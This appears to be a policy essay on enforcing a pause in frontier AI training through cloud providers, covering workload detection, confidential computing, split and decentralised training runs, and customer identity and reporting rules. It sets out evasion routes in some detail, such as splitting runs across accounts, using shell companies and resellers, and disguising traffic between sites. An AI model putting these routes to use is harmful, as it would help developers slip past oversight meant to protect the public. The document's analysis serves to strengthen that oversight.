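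Some measured false-alarm rates are worse than the one in a hundred used in the example. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06 per cent, the provider would get about 3,000 false alarms among all its jobs and 15 among the largest 500. But their rate is for a 30-second sample, and a job that runs for weeks produces many thousands of samples. Kimpson and colleagues' detector has a similar problem. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 per cent error rate would flag an innocent facility about three times a day. They therefore combine a day's evidence into a single verdict. If their rate of one in a thousand held up in a real cloud, the provider would get about 100 false alarms among all its jobs, and one every two months among the largest 500.

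The example works only if the forbidden jobs are among the largest. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP they almost certainly would be, but a run of 10^24 FLOP on 325 chips might not be. A customer who divided a run among several accounts could also drop out of the group.

Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure that relies less on the detector. The provider would list the few hardware configurations on which a customer could efficiently train a frontier model, check the identity of anyone who wanted to rent one, and ask them to declare in writing what work they intended to do. The detector would then only have to test whether the signals fitted the declaration, and staff would follow up the doubtful cases. A customer who wanted to break the ban would have to make a false declaration as well as disguise the run, and a prosecutor could use the declaration as evidence.

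### When the provider cannot look inside

Confidential computing removes the provider's technical ability to read the code and data. Nvidia's H100 and the data-centre processors of Intel and AMD contain a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the machine's owner cannot access. Before sending any code or data, the customer's software requests a signed report of the chip's identity and settings, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The software and the chip then agree on an encryption key, and the customer sends the code and data in encrypted form. The chip has to decrypt them to run the computation, but does so only inside the protected area.

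Under confidential computing, the provider still knows how many chips the customer is renting, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Some readings from inside the chip may no longer be available, but a meter on the power cable still works. Confidential computing therefore affects a moratorium less than the cloud objection implies, since it mainly hides things that providers do not look at anyway. It does, however, prevent the provider or a court from inspecting the machine's memory to find out whether a suspicion is justified.

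The protection slows computing more when more data crosses the boundary of the protected area. Calculations inside it run at full speed, but the hardware has to encrypt whatever leaves and decrypt whatever enters. A single chip running a finished model sends out very little data, while chips in a large training run exchange results about once a second, so the slowdown in training should be greater. We found no measurement for a run across thousands of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the protection would withstand every government's attempts to break it.

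Homomorphic encryption, a more radical technique, lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a customer would not have to trust the chip at all. But each encrypted number is often thousands of times the size of the original, and a single multiplication requires many operations. Every step also adds a little random noise, and the computer must periodically run a slow procedure to reduce the noise before it corrupts the result. Training consists of an enormous number of such steps in sequence.

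Even a thousandfold slowdown, which would be optimistic for this kind of work, would raise the number of H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP from 325 to 325,000. A customer who hid a training run this way would need one of the largest clusters in the world, and the provider would notice an order of that size long before it needed to examine the code.

### Letting the customer prove what it ran

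A provider can also leave it to the customer to prove what its code does. Heim and colleagues describe how a trusted execution environment could sign a statement about the work inside it, for instance that the customer used a certain set of data, without revealing the data. When they wrote, developers had not fully tested such methods in commercial use.

Yonadav Shavit had already proposed a more complete system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to show how it produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large cluster outside the system.

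The records have to be hard to fake. This is a variant of a problem that computer scientists call proof of learning. In the usual solution, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them. An inspector picks a few stretches between saved versions at random, repeats the training, and compares the results. If the developer has saved 1,000 versions at regular intervals, repeating five stretches takes about 0.5 per cent of the computation in the original run. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to allow small discrepancies, which a dishonest developer may try to exploit.

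The inspector also needs access to the training data, which may be the developer's most valuable secret. Heim and colleagues point out that a later method for verifying training data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, has the same drawback. Its inventors left a fully private version for future work.

A moratorium is harder to enforce because the customer also has to prove that it did not carry out a forbidden run. Honest records of one small training run don't show what the other chips were doing, so the customer would have to account for all the chip-hours on its bill. Shavit's random snapshots help because an inspector can demand an explanation for any weights found in them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG, a proposed family of secure chip designs, still at an early stage, that would keep a complete record of a chip's operations and so could prove that certain operations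 never took place.

The experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed widely about whether such hardware could ever serve for verification between states. Some thought it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and others thought it was impossible. The requirements are lighter for a cloud provider checking its own customers, because the provider owns the building and can guard the machines. But the provider would still have to replace or modify chips already in use, and a moratorium adopted soon would have to rely on billing records, meters and declarations.

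### Schneider-Joseph's objection and the replies

David Schneider-Joseph, who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, thinks the search for a technical solution has failed. He argues that whether a slowdown would be a modest delay in exchange for a much lower risk of catastrophe, as its supporters often say, depends on how a government brings it about. Strict control over the world's computing power would make whoever exercised it enormously powerful, and he fears it could lead to permanent authoritarian rule, especially while democracies are weakening.

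His technical argument makes the same contrast with uranium as the Brookings commentary, but applies it to privacy. Inspectors can monitor the power stations that use uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. He thinks nobody can control AI chips to the proposed degree without intruding on the privacy and freedom of everyone who relies on them. He shared Shavit's hope for a mechanism that would identify only the excessively risky uses and protect nearly everyone else's privacy, but after months of looking he concluded that there was probably none. He still accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules.

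He is surely right that a power meter cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Under a moratorium based on total FLOP, however, the provider would only have to establish the type and size of the work. This makes the technical task much easier but the law cruder, because a drug company training a very large and perfectly safe model would also have to stop.

Rahman and Tajdari respond to privacy concerns by saying that their readings reveal only the physical effects of the code or data, not its content. That is true of how they use the readings, but the same kind of signal can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used such signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and even to reconstruct users' text. A provider that took ten million readings a second from every chip would hold sensitive information about its customers. Taking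 two readings a second from a rack would give it far less, and may be enough for large clusters.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to similar objections, though not to Schneider-Joseph himself. It defends Plan A, a proposal for the US and China to regulate AI jointly by requiring chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspection. The essay compares this to the rules for medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance for manufacturers, doctors and pharmacies but have not produced a police state. It estimates that the chip industry would go from about average regulation to being among the most heavily regulated 5 per cent of industries. The system would not at first cover ordinary laptops and phones.

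The comparison works well for factories and data-centre owners, who are few and large, but it is less reassuring about their customers. According to the essay, pharmacies enter each sale of these medicines in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the rules reach individual patients. Whether a moratorium would similarly reach people who rent computing power depends mainly on the threshold. If it were so low that providers had to ask start-ups and university groups to justify their work, Schneider-Joseph's worry about intrusion would be much harder to dismiss.

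Schneider-Joseph has a separate worry about the concentration of power, which better detectors would not relieve. Astral Codex Ten answers that an unregulated race could also leave one company or government in control, and that Plan A would spread advanced AI among several countries and ten or more companies. But the plan also includes chips that either the American or the Chinese government could eventually halt at any time, which is close to what Schneider-Joseph fears. A moratorium on training could be enforced on rented computers without such a switch, because a provider can already shut down any customer's machines.

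## Splitting a training run across accounts, providers and sites

A provider can shut down a forbidden training run only if it recognises one, and most proposed rules rely on size to identify such runs. If the duty to check or report begins when one account or cluster passes a certain number of FLOP, a customer can divide the work among several accounts or clusters, each below the threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, a term adapted from banking. US banks have to report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and some depositors pay in several smaller sums to avoid the report. Congress made this splitting a crime, even when the money is honestly earned, and banks have to add up the deposits they know one person has made in a day.

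A customer can split a training run into stages, with each account continuing from the weights the previous one saved, or across several clusters working at once. Running it in stages loses little efficiency, because each stage uses an ordinary cluster, and anyone watching a single account sees only part of the run. Training on several clusters at once used to be impractical for large models, but published research has made it much easier.

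### Why training normally happens in one place

The chips in a training run send one another corrections to the model's weights several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The corrections are about as large as the model itself. The links between servers in a data centre can handle this because they carry tens of gigabytes a second with delays of a few microseconds. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that ordinary internet connections are about a thousand times slower and add delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each exchange over a typical home connection would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

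Researchers have cut the traffic between sites in two ways. A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results. Other methods shrink each message by sending only the most important corrections, in rounded numbers. Both approaches make the trained model somewhat worse, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from the experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. A naive extrapolation of this trend to 10,000 sites implies that an equally good model would need six times as much computation.

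### The public record

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies linking their own data centres from volunteers or small firms pooling machines over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches an example of the first kind, a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. An agency could hardly miss sites that large, so pooled runs matter more for evasion. The table lists the largest public pooled runs, with the total compute for each estimated at six FLOP per weight for every word fragment processed in training.

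| Run | Year | Weights | Word fragments | Total FLOP | Grok 4 used about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times more |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times more |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times more |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times more |

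*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants joined the run, with about 17 contributing at any one time. The machines spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing and 70 seconds of each 21-minute round exchanging results. The finished model is roughly as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Pluralis-8B is much smaller but was trained on less powerful hardware. Its 330 contributed machines were mostly consumer graphics cards, which joined and left hundreds of times in 40 days, yet the run reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of a central cluster.

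Neither project tested whether a training run could be kept secret. Both recruited strangers openly, so an agency could have learned of them from the internet. Lidin and colleagues also expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which compute as fast as 18 H100s. The MIRI draft treaty requires registration above the equivalent of 16 H100s, so every participant would have had to register.

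At the end of 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, these projects would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. A network with the computing power of Folding@home, the largest volunteer project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The two runs of 2026 do not continue the 20-fold growth, as the computation each used is within or below the range that Epoch AI gave for earlier projects.

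For a moratorium, however, the size of a training run relative to the threshold matters more than its size relative to the frontier. Training Covenant-72B took almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the outright bans in the two proposals would begin to apply. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 200 times as much computation.

### A simulation of hidden sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how far a determined developer could go beyond the training runs on public record. It tests the draft treaty from MIRI, Rahman's employer. In the simulated run, which nobody has carried out, the developer buys chips, keeps every site below the registration limit, connects the sites by ordinary internet links and has up to two years.

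| Target (FLOP) | Cost of hardware | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Between the second and third rows, the cost rises more than 120-fold, but the model improves only as much as it would if an ordinary run used three times the computation. With thousands of sites, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Small sites also lack the memory for a large model, so the developer trains a model that is too small and trains it for far too long.

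The low figure is more believable than the high one. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. A more cautious assumption about one of the compression methods almost halves the result at 2,000 sites. The simulation also places no limit on the developer's supply of good training data. Rahman still considers the main finding, that a split run can cross the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, to be robust.

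### From bought chips to rented ones

Rahman's figures are for hardware that the developer buys and keeps, whereas a renter pays by the hour and needs no buildings or technicians. Splitting a run across rented hardware would in principle also reduce efficiency, but the loss should be smaller because cloud data centres have much better connections than the 100 megabits a second in the simulation. Even at the 80 per cent efficiency simulated for 10^24 FLOP, the lower rental estimate given earlier would rise only from $2.1 million to about $2.6 million, and the added cost alone would not deter anyone who could already afford the run.

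The simulated developer hides its chips from everyone, whereas a renter's chips are in a known building and belong to a company that meters them and can switch them off. Registering small sites would not help here, because the data centre is far above any registration limit. Catching a split training run depends on whether anybody adds up the computing used in its separate pieces.

### Adding up a customer's use

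Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers report certain rentals, much as banks report certain deposits. Each provider would flag any job that might be part of a training run, based on its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. It would report these jobs to a central body, using a code in place of the customer's name. That body would add together consecutive jobs, and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If their total operations passed the legal threshold, or their combined speed was high enough for a frontier run, inspectors would examine them more closely.

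The total number of operations a customer runs is harder to fake than the pattern of activity used to classify workloads, because a customer can add misleading activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training requires.

Providers have to mark jobs well below the size of the banned run, or the pieces of a split run will escape notice. For a ban at 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest marking jobs from 10^24 FLOP. A job that size costs at least $2 million to rent, and few customers would be affected. If the ban were at 10^24 FLOP, the same margin would mean marking jobs from 10^22 FLOP. That is about 7,000 hours on an H100, or some $20,000 at November's market price, and many start-ups and university groups spend that much.

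The proposal also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, that they know who their customers are, and that they will share reports. The first assumption is reasonable for the largest models, but it fails at 10^24 FLOP, where a few hundred chips are enough and smaller clouds and marketplaces could also host a run. A provider in a country outside the scheme would leave a gap at any threshold. Seferis and Fist reasonably regard this as a political problem rather than a technical one, but that does not make it easier to solve. They did not test their method on real cloud records.

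A moratorium would also undermine their assumption that a run is effectively prevented if the evader needs three years or more. They expect the frontier to have moved on by then, but a moratorium is meant to stop it from moving. Rahman calculates that at today's pace of progress a developer gains nothing by training for longer than about four and a half months, because a run started later on better chips would overtake it. Under the MIRI treaty that limit would stretch to about two years. Providers would therefore have to keep their records for years and continue adding to them.

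Seferis and Fist admit that their method could fail if the parts of a split run hardly needed to communicate. The experiments they cite used four servers and models of up to a billion weights, and they doubted that the technique would scale. Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument, although its participants still exchanged data in every round. Rahman thinks such traffic is easy to disguise and gives monitoring by internet companies the lowest rating of any countermeasure. Regulators could avoid this dispute by adding up all of a customer's large jobs, whether or not they exchange data. This would cause more false alarms, since a university with a hundred separate projects would look like one very large developer.

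The US government adopted its own adding-up clause in November 2026. A BIS rule now requires an export licence for chips going to a data centre that gives a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of chip power. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The total can extend across "linked data centers" and includes access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A customer also cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary, because the rule applies based on the ultimate parent company.

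The clause would need changes before it could help enforce a moratorium. It limits the computing power a customer has at one time, but not the total computation the customer performs. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s complete about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the limit in the two proposals for a ban. The definition of a link may also be too narrow. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked sites as ones that share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole. That definition fits one operator's network better than machines that a customer has connected across two rival clouds.

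### A limit on memory

MIRI's draft already forbade splitting, since its definition of a "covered chip cluster" includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together". But an inspector who found one small site might not have been able to prove that it was part of a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore amends the definition. Owners would have to register any cluster that is faster than 16 H100s or has more memory attached to its chips than the 1,280 gigabytes on 16 H100s.

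Memory matters because a site has to hold the whole model or share it with other sites, and sharing greatly increases the traffic between them. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below a limit on speed alone and still hold a large model. Rahman estimates that the amendment cuts the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and each extra site would add to the chance of discovery. The extra cost would not stop a rich evader. MIRI describes the cost as nearly doubling, while Rahman's paper gives an increase of about 50 per cent for 10^25 FLOP.

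Rahman expects little inconvenience for anyone else, because research workstations and ordinary eight-chip servers fall below the limit. Servers with eight H100s do, but a server with eight B200s has more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory and exceeds both limits. More owners will therefore have to register as laboratories and companies replace their equipment.

The amendment adds little for cloud data centres, which are already covered. But a regulator could apply the same idea to their customers by requiring providers to report them based on the memory they rent as well as the chip-hours they use, since providers know both.

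### Tracking chips and following the money

A split run wastes computing power and so needs more chips, which makes a chip registry more useful against it than against a single cluster. Owners would report each chip they acquire, transfer or scrap. Future chips could also confirm their location by answering signals from servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in its reply limits how far away a chip can be. If many chips stopped answering at once, that would be a warning. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private evaders and moderately effective against states.

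Today's chips do not have this feature, and an update cannot add it to many of them. The registry would also have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A registry that missed 1 per cent would leave 157,000 unaccounted for. These would be scattered among many owners, but 325 are enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Some governments have begun to collect parts of this information. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

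The registry would show only that rented chips are where they should be. It would still help indirectly, by showing which companies own enough chips to host a large training run and therefore have to take part in adding up computing use across providers.

Payments can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Rahman compares the task to anti-money-laundering work and thinks a private company could not easily hide purchases as large as the bigger runs require. A split run as large as Llama 3.1 405B would take about $441 million of hardware. A run that needed only $1.6 million of hardware would be much easier to hide, because plenty of businesses spend that much on computers. A renter leaves more records than a buyer, including an invoice for every machine, and an investigator who finds one company paying for several accounts has grounds to add up their computing use.

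### Insiders and inspections

Every hidden site needs people to install and repair its machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman proposes rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rewards need no new hardware and could begin at once, but they would be less effective against another state, whose employees are hard to reach and protect.

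MIRI says it would be impossible to keep such a secret among the technicians needed for "tens of thousands" of sites. In Rahman's simulation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes fewer than 5,000 sites, and one of 10^24 takes only a handful, which a small, loyal team could maintain. A renter needs even fewer people, because the provider's staff maintain the machines without knowing what they are used for. In that case, the most likely informants are the engineers who run the training and the accountants who pay for it.

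Under the MIRI treaty, governments could also demand inspections at short notice, as the United States and Russia did at each other's nuclear sites. Evidence from one site may reveal the others. But a run that uses newer training methods can continue after losing a site, so Rahman advises inspectors to visit all suspected sites at the same time. Providers would also have to act together, because a customer who loses one account can continue the run on the others.

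## Identity checks, reporting duties and powers to cut customers off

To add up one customer's use across several accounts, somebody has to know that the accounts belong to the same customer. Banks must by law identify their customers, but cloud providers mostly do so to get paid and keep fraudsters out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that would make providers do more to identify customers, reports what the industry told the US Commerce Department in a 2021 consultation. Providers had no standard set of details they collected before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment.

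### A know-your-customer scheme for computing

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how the banks' methods could apply to the cloud. Their scheme starts with a threshold in total FLOP, which they suggested setting at the level of GPT-4. That model had cost an estimated $50 million to train, and only a handful of models had reached its level by 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, lowering it as algorithms improved or raising it if society became better at handling the risks. Providers would set themselves warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without having passed the checks.

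A customer approaching the threshold must identify itself. A company gives its name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number. It also names its beneficial owners (the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25 per cent of it) and gives their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider checks all this information against government registers. It also asks in general terms what the computing is for, and whether the customer will sublet any of it.

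After that, the provider watches for use that does not fit the customer's stated purpose and reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include a place on a sanctions list, close ties to a country of concern or money from an unclear source. It might also include a request for far more computing than the leading models need, which would be a useful warning under a moratorium. The provider keeps a record of every large rental it grants or refuses.

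Egan and Heim wanted the US government to forbid large rentals to organisations on the Entity List, a BIS list of mostly foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The government could also order a provider to pause or end its service to a customer who broke the rules. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can cut off a renter at any time, but a government cannot recall an exported chip.

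A moratorium could use the same system but require the provider to refuse every customer above the threshold. But Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, and those spending tens of millions of dollars to be negotiating with a sales team already. Those assumptions were fair for a training run the size of GPT-4's, but they are much weaker at 10^24 FLOP, because a customer can order enough chips for a run that size through a web page.

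A customer's total computation can also pass the threshold when no single run does. Egan and Heim note that developing a model, including trial runs, may take two to four times as much computation as the final training run. Counting such customers does little harm if the consequence is an identity check, but cutting them all off would also stop lawful work.

The history of banking suggests that the checks would achieve little without penalties. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but customers also became more inventive at avoiding being reported.

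### Providers as record keepers and enforcers

A year later, Heim, Egan and several co-authors described four roles for cloud providers: securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They compared these roles with the duties of airlines, which the law already requires to have security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people.

As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft. This matters for a moratorium because a thief who copies the weights of an existing model does not need to train one. As a record keeper, it stores records of who used how much computing, so that investigators can later connect a model with the people who trained it. As a verifier, it checks customers' claims, for example that a training run stayed below a reporting threshold. As an enforcer, it limits or ends access for customers who lack a required licence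 or break other rules.

Records alone would help a government punish a forbidden training run after it ended. To prevent one, the provider also has to check its customers and enforce the rules, and it needs legal authority to act against a paying customer. Providers have some experience of such duties, since laws on child sexual abuse material already require them to report what they find and, in some countries, to look for it.

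In 2024 the US government was beginning to require cloud providers to keep records on their customers, but only foreign ones. Heim and colleagues wanted the records to also cover domestic customers who used enough computing to train a frontier model. Records on domestic customers would be even more necessary under a moratorium, because most of the companies it would stop are American.

### The American measures since 2021

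The US rules began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, using them for attacks and abandoning them before investigators could find out who had paid. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order also authorised "special measures" against accounts used for attacks. Commerce could bar or put conditions on accounts for customers in a foreign country where many people misused American clouds, or for particular foreign persons with a record of misusing them.

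The order still appears to be in force, but it has no effect on providers until Commerce completes the rules, which it took three years to propose. The proposed text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, covers every provider of raw computing and includes free trial accounts. Before opening an account, the provider would have to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the rest of the rule would not apply. A foreign customer would have to supply a name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. The provider would also have to log the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, and keep its records for two years after the account closed.

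The special measures in the proposal would be too slow to stop a training run. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply after Commerce decided on a measure, and a customer could finish a run in 90 days. The measures are also limited to cases of hacking, so Commerce would have no grounds to use them against a foreign company that trained an enormous model but attacked nobody.

The proposal's AI provisions came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. A provider would have 15 days to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the planned start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the weights. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. The duty would also cover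 unusual arrangements, such as an American provider investing in a foreign developer and paying partly in cloud credits. A provider with an approved programme against abuse could be excused from the identity checks but would still have to report training runs.

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks still had a basis in an order he had issued in 2021. In March 2025, AGORA listed the whole rule as proposed and not enacted. It is unclear whether Commerce has done any more work on it.

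The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a separate proposal issued in September 2024, would have required American companies to report on large training runs and computing clusters. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The duty would have begun at 10^26 operations for a model, and at 10^20 operations a second for a cluster whose machines were connected by links carrying at least 300 gigabits a second.

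A cluster of that speed has about 100,000 H100s, or 50,000 if 8-bit operations count. A developer can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with 32,500, so the owner of a cluster large enough for such a run might have had nothing to report. The developer would still have had to report the run, but a false declaration would have been harder to catch without a report from the owner to compare it with.

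The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the proposal would only let BIS collect information and ask further questions, which a company would have to answer within seven days. It gave BIS no power to stop anything. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, two months before Trump revoked the order that had called for it. The legal basis for the reports, the Defense Production Act of 1950, remains in force, so a later administration could propose them again.

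Export law has since introduced some customer checks. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review.

### Sanctions already cover services

The US International Emergency Economic Powers Act already forces cloud providers to refuse certain customers. It lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and freeze the property of people and organisations connected with that threat. The Treasury names them in its Specially Designated Nationals list, and the president's orders normally forbid Americans to provide "funds, goods, or services" to anyone on the list.

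Renting out a server counts as a service, so an American provider may not rent one to a listed person without the Treasury's permission, even if the chip stays in the United States and the customer only wants to run payroll software. The ban also covers any company in which listed persons together own at least 50 per cent. A provider can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know who the customer was, so it has a strong reason to check customers' names and owners.

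Resellers are a weak point here too. In 2023 Microsoft paid the Treasury about $3 million to settle claims that it had supplied software and services to sanctioned customers, many of them in Russia and Crimea. It had made many of the sales through partner companies and did not always receive full information about the final customer.

Sanctions show that a government can require cloud providers to refuse service and that large providers can build the systems to do it. But a provider enforces sanctions by checking customers against a list of names, which takes seconds, whereas a moratorium would require it to judge what an unlisted customer was doing. The president also could not simply add an American AI company to the list for training too large a model, because sanctions powers require an emergency that comes largely from abroad and cover property in which a foreigner has an interest.

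### Europe, California and Asia

The main AI laws with compute thresholds put their duties on different companies.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | The developer must | The cloud provider must | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Do nothing | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | Do nothing | In force since January 2026 |
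| California's SB 1047 | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | Have a safety plan and a means of shutting the model down before training starts | Identify customers, ask their purpose, keep records, be able to shut them down | Vetoed September 2024 |

The AI Act uses "provider" to mean the developer of a model, so a company that only rents out the chips has no duties under these provisions. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may arrive during training. The Commission can then demand documents, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market or withdraw it. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale or into use, so a developer that kept its model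 to itself could argue that most of the Act did not apply.

SB 1047 came closest to Egan and Heim's scheme, and would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones. When a customer wanted enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a large cluster would have had to obtain the customer's identity, source of payment and business purpose. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down everything the customer was running. Like the BIS proposal, the bill defined a large cluster as one capable of 10^20 operations a second, so both would have left out some clusters big enough to train a covered model.

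Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the duties for cloud operators. His argument applies to any moratorium with a compute threshold, but it is a reason to add other rules for small models and does not show that checks on large rentals would fail.

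The EU also collects information about data centres for energy policy. Since 2024, operators have had to report the energy and water use of each site with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the rule covers sites with roughly 400 chips or more, close to the 325 needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP. The reports would give an inspector a fairly good list of buildings to visit, but they do not include customers' names.

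India has had a know-your-customer rule for the cloud since 2022. Its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, requires data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's verified name and address, ownership, period of hire and purpose, and to keep the records for five years after the customer leaves. The rule is meant to improve cybersecurity and applies to customers of every size. It shows that a large country can impose such a duty on the whole industry, though customers can lie about their purpose.

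South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and manage the models' risks. A draft decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. As in Europe, these duties apply to AI companies but not to companies that only rent out chips. Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose information about their chips and power, but not about their customers.

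### Shell companies, resellers and stolen accounts

A customer who wants to hide can set up a company with an innocent name and a respectable director. Under the US proposal of 2024, a foreign developer would gain more by finding Americans willing to pose as the owners, because the provider would then have no further duties. The 25 per cent ownership threshold is also easy to avoid, since five partners who own 20 per cent each all fall below it. The proposal would still cover anyone who exercised substantial control, but a provider may struggle to identify them.

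Egan and Heim expected a new federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, to make this harder, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. Their other argument, which has held up better, is that so few customers want enough computing for a frontier model that officials could investigate each one. A shell company with no products or visible staff will attract attention if it orders $200 million of computing, even if its papers are in order, but it may not if it orders $2 million.

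A reseller can conceal the customer without forging anything, because a provider that sells capacity in bulk may know only the company that bought it. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that Commerce's definition of a provider "Ignores Market Realities on Customer Information Access". Commerce's answer was to make each provider responsible for its foreign resellers, which would have to carry out the same identity checks. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct a problem would have to end the relationship within 30 days. A simpler rule might work for very large rentals, forbidding anyone to resell more than a certain amount of computing without naming the final user.

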